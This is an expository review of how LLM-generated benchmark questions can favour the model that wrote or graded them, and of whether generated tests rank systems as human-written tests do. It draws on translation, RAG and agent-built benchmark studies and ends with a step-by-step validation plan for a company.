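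Most of the improvement in the second column comes from dilution. When T generators contribute equal shares, each model writes one question in T, so a self-bias of 0.100 should shrink to about 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven. The measured values are somewhat lower because a model tends to score slightly below average on questions that favour another model.

Dilution is fair to the generators, since each has an advantage on its own share of the questions, but it puts a model that wrote none of them at a disadvantage. If each of seven generators keeps a seventh of a 6-point advantage, an equally capable outsider scores nearly a point below all of them. The gap is small, but it affects the new models that people usually want to compare with the old ones.

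A longer test doesn't help much either. When the team doubled the number of questions twice, self-bias stayed at 0.021 with equal shares and fell from 0.014 to 0.011 with weighting.

Pooling also can't correct a mistake that all the generators share. Suppose they all give 1904 as the year the Red Sox first went to the World Series. Whichever model writes the item, the key will be wrong, and the others will confirm it during label calibration. Each generator then scores the point, and an outsider that gives the correct answer, 1903, does not. If 4% of the keys are wrong in this way, and the generators repeat 70% of the errors while an outsider repeats 20%, the generators gain 2 points over the outsider (0.04 × (0.70 − 0.20)). This gain is the same with three generators as with seven.

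Weighting could make the problem worse, because it favors generators that agree with each other. If six generators make the same mistakes and the seventh doesn't, the seventh may get the smallest share of the test.

Five of the seven generators in *Silencer* come from two model families. Two are GPT-4o models and three are Qwen models, including one that DeepSeek trained further. Yuan and colleagues did not report how many of the remaining wrong answer keys several generators agreed on, so the size of the shared error is unknown.

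### Translation tests that put their writer first

Xu and colleagues used ranks to measure self-bias. Their revised paper covers more settings than the first version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara (spoken in the Andes) and Luo (spoken in East Africa).

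For each text, the team ranked the three translations, with 1 as the best. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means that it does better on its own. These are the average ranks when each model both wrote the texts and graded the translations:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
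|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Gemini's self-bias, for example, is 1.22 − (1.51 + 1.46)/2, or about −0.26. All three models came first on their own tests, so anyone using just one of these tests would have picked the model that wrote it as the best translator.

Xu and colleagues also measured writing and grading separately, with an independent program, MetricX-QE, as the grader in the first case and human-written texts in the second:

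| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Grading had a larger effect than writing for every model. Xu and colleagues say the two effects compound, since doing both was worse than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both was no worse than grading alone, so only Claude's results fit that claim. The comparison is loose because the second row uses different texts.

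The method also tends to exaggerate how much each model favours itself. If Claude's test favours Claude, the other two models will rank lower on it, so their own tests will seem to favour them more than they do. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by using a human-written test. Xu and colleagues used other models as the standard because good human-written tests are scarce in these languages.

### Repetitive text and the effect of filtering

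Xu and colleagues trace much of the writing effect to a lack of variety in the texts. They counted a text as degenerate if it had at least ten repeated four-word sequences, as did 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats the same word dozens of times, but its English translation is a normal paragraph about mobile phones.

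Gemini was slightly better than the other models at repairing its own degenerate texts. When the models translated these texts from Bemba, the repetition remained 81% of the time with Gemini, 87% with GPT-4.1 and 95% with Claude. From Aymara, the figures were 90%, 94% and 94%. GPT-4.1 had only 23 degenerate texts, and its results went in opposite directions in the two languages.

Degenerate text can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 wrote far less of it than Gemini but gained more from writing the test. Claude wrote none, yet it had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and graded the test.

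Milder repetition may also matter. The team gave each text a similarity score based on the sequences of letters it shared with the same model's other texts. From each set of 200, they took the 50 most similar texts, the 50 least similar and 50 at random, and again had the independent program grade the translations:

| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
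| Random | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Least similar | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

Compared with a random selection, filtering removed Claude's small self-bias but only about a fifth of Gemini's and GPT-4.1's. It also discarded three quarters of the texts. When the models graded the translations themselves, filtering moved Gemini's self-bias closer to zero, from −0.34 to −0.25, but made almost no difference for the other two.

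Xu and colleagues tried the same approach with chatbots. The models wrote open-ended prompts in English, Korean, Bemba and Aymara, then answered them and graded the answers. Negative self-bias scores mean that a model favours itself. In English, the scores were close to zero for Gemini (−0.02) and Claude (0.01), but −0.21 for GPT-4.1. In Bemba, they were −0.39 for Gemini, −0.18 for Claude and −0.22 for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Claude therefore favoured themselves much more in a language they perform less well in, while GPT-4.1 did so about equally in both.

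Self-bias mattered much less when the examinees were weaker than the generators and clearly different from each other. Three smaller open-weight models ranked in the same order on Bemba tests whichever of the three large models was the generator. Gemma 3 27B came first, followed by Mistral Large and then Qwen3 32B. A team can reduce self-bias by choosing a generator much stronger than the models it wants to compare and leaving the generator out of the ranking.

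### Measurements on questions about documents

The experiments so far involve mathematics, general knowledge and translation. Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *RAGalyst*, measured self-bias in a RAG system. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B each wrote 500 questions and keys from military documents, with automatic checks on whether the document supported them. All three models then answered all the questions using the same search system, and a model graded the answers from 0 to 1:

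| Examinee | GPT-4o mini's questions | Gemini's questions | Qwen's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.888 |

Gao and colleagues saw little evidence of bias, because only Qwen got its highest score on its own questions. Maheshwari and colleagues' bias factor accounts for differences in difficulty, which that comparison ignores. For this table, the bias factor is −0.003 for GPT-4o mini, −0.002 for Gemini and 0.005 for Qwen, so the average is practically zero. GPT-4o mini came last on all three tests, including its own.

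An experiment of this size could miss a small advantage. Suppose two models each write 500 questions and get about 75% right, and their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 95% margin of error on their average advantage is then about 2.7 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 3,600 questions from each model.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions from passages in SQuAD2, Natural Questions and other datasets. Some of the models wrote long questions full of helpful detail, which seemed to make the questions easier for every model, not just the one that wrote them. On GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice questions, every model scored close to 100%.

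Majurski and Matuszek also noticed that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, sometimes added its own knowledge to what the passage said. Giving a generator a passage therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer keys come from the passage. This matters for self-bias because the generator can repeat the answers it added from memory when it takes the test closed-book.

Studies of search systems offer some evidence on whether models gain from choosing and wording the test questions. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports little or no advantage for systems built on T5 or GPT-4 when the same model had written the search queries. Rahmani and colleagues later found an extra gain for GPT-based systems when GPT-4 also judged which documents were relevant.

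### Averages can hide large differences

Several other recent tests also show no general advantage. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models wrote tests on finding the faulty part of a text. No family had the top-scoring model on the test it wrote, and each family's average advantage on its own test was close to zero.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, reports that models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by a model from their own family. But the difference varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 completed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the rest. Without its family's tasks, GLM-5.1 would fall from a clear second place to level with the third-place model.

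These individual figures don't prove that the tasks favoured or hurt any model, because GLM's tasks may have been easier for every model and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. A high score for a generator's family doesn't prove bias either. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the generators' families scored 5.9 points higher overall than the others. Their lead was no larger on the tasks that models had written, so they were probably just better models.

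Grading seems to cause less trouble in RAG tests than in translation. *DeclineCraft* compared three judges and found that Gemma favoured its own family by 1.0 point and Qwen by 1.8 points. Averaging all three judges' scores reduces each preference to about a third of its size. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges overlook errors in answers from their own model. They caught errors at a rate only 0.5 points lower on those answers (95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher).

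The difference from translation makes sense, because a judge of translations has to decide which version reads better and may prefer its own style.

### What should carry over to extracted answers

None of these studies used a small model fine-tuned to extract answers from passages and write questions about them. We can therefore only infer from the causes of this bias how much such a model's questions would favour it or a related model.

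| Cause | Likely effect with a fine-tuned extractor |
|---|---|
| Repeating wrong keys | Small in a closed-book test; possible in an open-book test if both models misread the passage in the same way |
| Choice of questions | Small, since the extractor learned from people which answers to pick |
| Wording | Small, since people also wrote the training questions |
| Repetitive source texts | None, if people wrote the passages |
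| Grading | None with exact match |
| Filtering with an examinee | Potentially large, and not measured in any of these studies |

The entries for question choice and wording assume that people, not another model, wrote the training examples.

The *Silencer* results give a rough estimate of the advantage. If the part from wrong keys disappears and the other two effects stay the same, self-bias would be about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding, or 2.7 and 0.8 points on a test with an average score of 60%. Factoid questions are closer to language understanding, and Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with an advantage that small. A point or less is therefore a reasonable guess for a clean extractor, but a test builder who wants to rank models a point apart would have to measure the advantage.

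The simplest way to check whether models gain on questions written by a related model is to have two unrelated generators write questions about the same passages, then compare how the tested models do on each set. If a model does better against the others on questions from the generator it is related to, the benchmark builder can score it only on the other set. The two sets will probably differ in difficulty, so every score should then be relative to the average for the models that answered the same questions.

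## Whether generated tests rank systems as human-written tests do

A generated test that favours none of the systems can still rank them in the wrong order, because its questions may differ from the ones people ask. Researchers usually check for this by scoring the same systems on the generated test and a human-written one, then comparing the two rankings with a statistic such as Kendall's tau. If the rankings match, a team that has only the generated test can expect to choose the same system as it would with the human-written one.

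In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) use the term "benchmark agreement testing" for checking whether benchmarks rank systems similarly. They analysed published results for more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and found that the outcome depends heavily on choices that most teams make arbitrarily.

### When agreement misleads

The first choice is how many systems to compare, since tau is coarse when there are only a few:

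| Systems | Pairs | Change in tau when one pair swaps | Lowest tau that a random order reaches less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

With four systems, only a perfect match between rankings is convincing. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of models in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with those from four other benchmarks and found tau values of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00. It rightly calls these values "descriptive rather than significant".

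Perlitz and colleagues drew random sets of models and found that the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25 for small sets. They recommend at least ten models.

Agreement is also easy to get when the systems differ greatly in strength. Suppose five of ten systems are strong and five are weak, and both tests separate the two groups but order the systems within each group at random. The tests then agree on all 25 pairs of a strong and a weak system and, on average, on half of the other 20, so tau is (35 − 10)/45, or about 0.56. Yet the generated test doesn't help the builder choose among the strong systems, which is usually the goal. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed less on models of adjacent rank than on random sets of the same size, and almost never agreed on the top three. They therefore advise reporting agreement for groups of five, ten and twenty models that are adjacent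 in rank.

When a generated test and a human-written test rank systems differently, the human-written test may be at fault. If it is saturated, much of its ranking is noise, which even a perfect generated test couldn't reproduce. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how often two models' scores on a benchmark differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores. This was true of 93% of pairs on SimpleQA, but only 62% on GSM8K, an old set of school mathematics problems.

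The measured agreement can also depend on which reasonable human-made reference is used. The second version of AlpacaEval, for example, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Perlitz and colleagues suggest combining several references by calculating the share of other models that each model beats on each benchmark, then averaging each model's shares.

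Tuning is harder to spot from the published result. A builder who keeps rewriting questions until six systems rank as they do on a human-written test has fitted the new test to those six. The matching ranks are then weak evidence that the test would place a seventh system correctly, so the builder needs to keep some systems out of the process until the test is finished.

There is no standard threshold for saying that two tests agree. *Benchmark^2* (2026) calls an average tau above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low, while others have used 0.8 as the threshold for both tau and Pearson correlation. Using one threshold for both is a mistake, because Pearson correlations tend to be higher than tau. On Perlitz and colleagues' fitted line, a tau of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81.

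They prefer to compare a new test with established ones. If established tests have an average tau of 0.70 with the reference and a standard deviation of 0.10, a new test passes if its tau is at least 0.60, one standard deviation below the average. Together, a combined reference, more models and this kind of threshold cut the standard deviation of their agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10.

### Changing the search or the answering model

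van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, made the most direct comparison for RAG systems. They used four collections of documents, with about 100 human questions and 100 generated ones for each:

- **SQuAD**, the Wikipedia reading test, has answers averaging four words.
- **ASQA** also uses Wikipedia, but its questions are deliberately ambiguous and its answers explain the possible meanings.
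- **Launchpad** has the documentation of a software product made by Pegasystems, the company where two of the researchers work. The 94 questions came from people using an internal assistant, and the answers average 70 words.
- **Sales** has the company's sales documents and 99 questions put to another assistant, with answers averaging 204 words.

GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and reference answers, usually five per document. The team left out round-trip checks and other filters to see how well the simplest method worked.

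The first experiment always used GPT-4o mini to answer the questions and changed only the search settings. The baseline gave the model up to five passages of about 1,000 words each. One variant gave it only one passage, and another gave it up to ten. A third always gave it ten, even if they matched the question poorly.

The team ranked the four systems by several measures. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording the response shares with the reference answer, and semantic similarity compares their embeddings. Context precision instead asks a model whether the useful passages came near the top of the search results. These are the average taus over the four collections:

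| Measure | Average tau | Pairs in opposite order, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.84 | 2 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 4 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.67 | 4 |
| Context precision | 0.08 | 11 |

The last column is what the averages imply if no systems tied, with six pairs in each of the four collections.

The 24 pairs aren't independent, because the same four systems appear in every collection, so finding only two disagreements is less impressive than it seems. Systems that received more text generally did better on both kinds of test, so a generated test could rank most pairs correctly even if it measured only the benefit of more text. The result supports using generated tests to choose how much text to retrieve, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish two good search methods.

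Context precision was high at every setting on the generated questions, because the first passage found was usually enough to answer them. But people's questions often needed more than one passage, so the system limited to one did clearly worse on most of the human tests.

The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. (The Llama model became unavailable before the Sales run, so that run compared only the other four.) This time the generated and human-written tests often ranked the models differently. Several combinations of measure and collection had taus near zero or negative. A negative tau means that models that did better on the generated test tended to do worse on the human-written one. In other combinations the two rankings agreed fairly well, but there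 was no pattern a builder could use to predict when they would.

### Why the models changed places

van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the two tests set different tasks. On SQuAD, a human question asks for the original meaning of the word "Norman", which takes a few words to answer, while a generated one asks who the Normans were and gets a sentence of history. On ASQA it is the other way round. People ask how many state parks Virginia has, which depends on the year, and GPT-4o asks which award an actor won at a particular festival in 2009. A model that writes good explanations may do well on one task and badly on the other.

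The other explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, so measures that count shared words may favour GPT-4o and models that write like it. In the first experiment, every system used the same answering model, which would have hidden such an effect.

The evidence is stronger for the explanation that the tasks differ. The lengths and examples show this difference directly, and the models also swapped ranks on two measures that don't use the reference answers. The wording of those answers can't explain that swap, although GPT-4o's questions might still suit some models. To test the style explanation, the team would have needed questions from a second, unrelated generator.

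Style may have affected the human-written tests too. For Launchpad and Sales, the company's AI assistants wrote the answers and people then edited them. Those reference answers may favour whichever model the assistants used.

A third possibility is that some of the low taus could come from chance alone. Suppose two models get about 70% of questions right, one is truly four points better, and their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. A test of 100 questions will put them in the wrong order 19% of the time, and two such tests will disagree 31% of the time, even if people wrote both. van Elburg and colleagues didn't test their taus for significance because they had so few systems. Their results are a good reason not to choose a model using an unvalidated test, but they don't show that generated tests usually get the order wrong.

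Part of the problem should be easier to avoid with factoid tests, because two tests can differ little in style if both ask for a single date or name and a script accepts the same variants. None of the four generated sets had this format.

### Generated tests are usually easier

The RAG systems consistently scored worse on the human-written questions than on the generated ones. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) prompted models to write new versions of two carefully crowdsourced reading datasets, one about negation and one about quantities. The new items often followed the annotation guidelines, but models again scored higher on them than on the originals.

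An easier test can still rank systems in the same order. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) tested models on classifying machine-written library documents and compared the results with those on real books and catalogue records. Rankings carried over more reliably than scores, though the tasks did not involve answering questions.

Two tests can also produce similar average scores but rank systems differently. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) gave 13 models questions whose source documents contradicted each other. On average, the models recognized 36.0% of 27 natural contradictions and 32.2% of 282 generated ones, which was not a significant difference. Their answers were faithful to the documents less often on the generated contradictions, scoring 0.684 compared with 0.827 on the natural ones. These figures are all averages over the 13 models, so two models could have ranked in the opposite order on the generated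 set without changing any of them.

### Questions from real users

In van Elburg and colleagues' study, generated questions did best at comparing search settings. But Kucia and Gawlik (2026) describe a case in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* where generated questions would have led to a bad choice of search settings. They were building an assistant for students at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

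The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. One generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote questions like "Timetable?" Rahmani and colleagues also found that real search queries were shorter than generated ones.

Three search setups used the same embedding model. The table gives the share of questions for which the right page appeared in the top five results. For the students, it covers only the 165 questions that a single page could answer:

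| Search setup | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, ChromaDB database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, Qdrant database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and matching words, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A team with only the generated questions would choose the last setup, which takes eight times as long as the first and is no better on the students' questions. Matching words helps with long questions that use many terms from the document, but a question like "Timetable?" has only one word to match.

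The students' questions show no clear difference between the setups, since the gap between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions out of 165. Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking is inverted is therefore too strong. The size of the generated set doesn't explain why its results differ from those on the students' questions, because in 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the last setup never scored below 82.4%.

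The students' questions also have flaws as a test of search. One page, the academic calendar, answers a quarter of the 165 questions. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 54.5%, the same as the best setup. The other 157 questions, almost half the total, needed live or personal information or were too vague to match to one document. The generated test had no such questions, so it couldn't measure whether the assistant would decline when it should. Students may also write more briefly in a survey than they would to a real assistant.

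### Agreement depends on the generator

Comparisons with more models give higher agreement, at least for some generators. Majurski and Matuszek had 13 models write questions from the passages of human-made datasets, and had the same 13 answer both the human questions and the generated ones. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, the Pearson correlation between the systems' ranks. It is often higher than tau. For example, if two adjacent systems in a ranking of four swap places, Spearman's correlation is 0.80 and tau is 0.67.

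These are some of Majurski and Matuszek's results:

| Generator | Multiple choice | Free-text answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Questions from several models, mixed | 0.91 | 0.61 |

In their summary, they report the 0.91 for the mixed multiple-choice test, and they write that the format did not change their findings. But the drop to 0.61 matters for tests that need free-text answers, such as factoid tests. Agreement was also easier to get because the models ranged from 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1.

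Llama 4 Maverick, the best generator for multiple choice, also rewrote the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and, for most of the datasets, wrote their incorrect answer options. Both tests may therefore share patterns in its writing. Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewriting and report minimal differences, so the effect is probably small. Choosing the best of 13 generators by how well its rankings agree with those from the human-written tests is also a form of tuning, so the winner would probably do a little worse with new models or new passages.

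In a separate experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote questions from textbooks in six subjects covered by MMLU-Pro. The Spearman correlation between systems' rankings on these questions and on the original test was 0.83, even though the two sets of questions did not cover the same topics. The researchers read 120 of the generated items and found 111 completely correct.

*YourBench* (2025) reports a perfect Spearman correlation between eight models' average scores on seven MMLU subjects and their average scores on tests generated to replace them. Across the 56 individual pairs of model and subject, the Pearson correlation is only 0.38. Part of the drop occurs because a subject can be harder in one version than in the other, which affects all eight models alike. Still, agreement on the overall average doesn't justify using a generated test to pick the best model for one subject.

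### Agents that build substitutes for costly benchmarks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, tested whether AI agents could build a cheap benchmark that ranks models as an expensive one does. The expensive ones were SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software repairs, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks on a computer's command line. These are not factoid questions, and the agents had to invent short tasks that predict success on long ones. This is much harder than writing more questions of the same kind, so the results say little about how well a factoid test would rank models. The procedure for checking the benchmarks, however, would work for any generated test:

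1. The agent gets the scores and working records of seven models on the expensive benchmark.
2. It has 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a program to mark them. It can try the tasks on the seven models and revise them as often as it likes.
3. After it submits the benchmark, all seven models answer again, along with three it had no access to.
4. The researchers count how many pairs of models the new benchmark puts in the same order as the expensive one. A tie on the new benchmark counts as wrong.

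Step 3 prevents an agent from gaining by inventing or selecting the models' answers. The table shows the share of pairs in the right order, first for pairs of the original seven and then for pairs with at least one new model:

| Builder | Terminal-Bench, original models | Terminal-Bench, with a new model | SWE-bench, original models | SWE-bench, with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 50% | 68% |
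| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 55% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 55% | 59% |

Over all pairs, five of the ten benchmarks did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The best result was Claude Opus 4.7's on Terminal-Bench, with 31 of 45 pairs in the right order (a tau of 0.38).

A generated benchmark needs to be tested on models that the agent did not use while building it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's benchmark for SWE-bench ordered 14 of 20 pairs correctly among the models the agent had worked with, but only 3 of 22 pairs that included a new model. The original models also need to be retested. While building its own benchmark for SWE-bench, GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting the parts of its score and raised agreement from 65% to 75%, but agreement was only 55% when the same models answered the submitted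 tasks again.

Some builders were also among the models being ranked, including Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three new models. Zhu and colleagues do not report how each builder scored on its own benchmark. If Claude's tasks favoured Claude, and Claude was in fact one of the strongest models, the bias would have made its benchmark look more accurate.

### A validation plan for a company

Suppose a company wants a model to answer staff questions from its own documents, and is considering models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would like to use a generated test of short factual questions. It could validate the test as follows:

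1. **Choose an unrelated generator.** A Qwen or Mistral model would do. If someone has fine-tuned it, the company should check which model wrote the training examples. No candidate should write the keys or filter the questions.
2. **Collect 400 human questions.** These should be questions that staff have really asked, for example at a help desk. Specialists write short keys from the documents without seeing a model's answer, and a second specialist checks them. At ten minutes a question, this takes about 67 hours.
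3. **Use 100 of them to improve the generator.** Kucia and Gawlik recommend 50 to 100 real questions for comparing length, topics and the share that the documents can't answer. The company adjusts its instructions until the generated questions are similar, and leaves the other 300 human questions alone.
4. **Assemble 12 systems.** These include all the candidates and several others of similar strength. Six are available while the company is building the test. The other six, including some of the candidates, stay out until the questions and marking rules are final.
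5. **Run all 12 on both tests.** Every system answers afresh with the same search settings, and the same program marks both tests.
6. **Measure how well the human test agrees with itself.** The company splits the 300 human questions into random halves, calculates tau between them, and repeats this many times. It then replaces one half with 150 generated questions. If tau hardly drops, the generated questions rank the systems about as well as more human questions would.

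Twelve systems make 66 pairs. Suppose the generated and human-written tests agree on the order of 57 pairs, which gives a tau of (57 − 9)/66, or 0.73. They agree on 14 of the 15 pairs among the first six systems and on 43 of the 51 pairs that include a held-out system. The drop from 93% to 84% suggests that the generated test is slightly tuned to the first six systems, but agreement remains fairly high for the other pairs. Two halves of the human-written test have an average tau of 0.70 with each other. Half of the human-written test and 150 generated questions have a tau of 0.64, which is nearly as good. Among the five best systems, though, the generated and human-written tests agree on only six of ten pairs, a tau of 0.20.

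The company can then decide how to use the test. The cut-offs below borrow the bands from *Benchmark^2* and are only a rough guide:

| Agreement, including held-out systems | What the generated test can decide |
|---|---|
| About as high as between human halves, overall and among the best systems | Which candidate to choose, if the gap is larger than the margin of error |
| Above 0.7 overall but low among the best systems | Which candidates to drop; human questions decide between the rest |
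| Between 0.4 and 0.7 | Nothing about which model to buy; it can still reveal faults after an update |
| Below 0.4 | Nothing about rankings until the company finds out how the questions differ |
| High for the first six systems, low for pairs with a held-out one | Nothing yet; the company must revise the test and validate it with new systems |

The second row applies in this example. The company drops the seven weakest systems and compares the other five on the 300 human-written questions. With that many questions, the 95% margin on the difference between two models that score around 75% is about five points. If the best two score 78% and 75%, the company can't tell which is more accurate and may as well take the cheaper one.

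It should also use the human questions to decide whether the winner is accurate enough to deploy, since generated questions tend to be easier. If it later wants to choose between search methods, it needs to repeat the comparison with systems that differ in search, because tests that agree on how to rank answering models may disagree on how to rank search methods. It also needs to repeat the comparison if a model related to the generator becomes a candidate.
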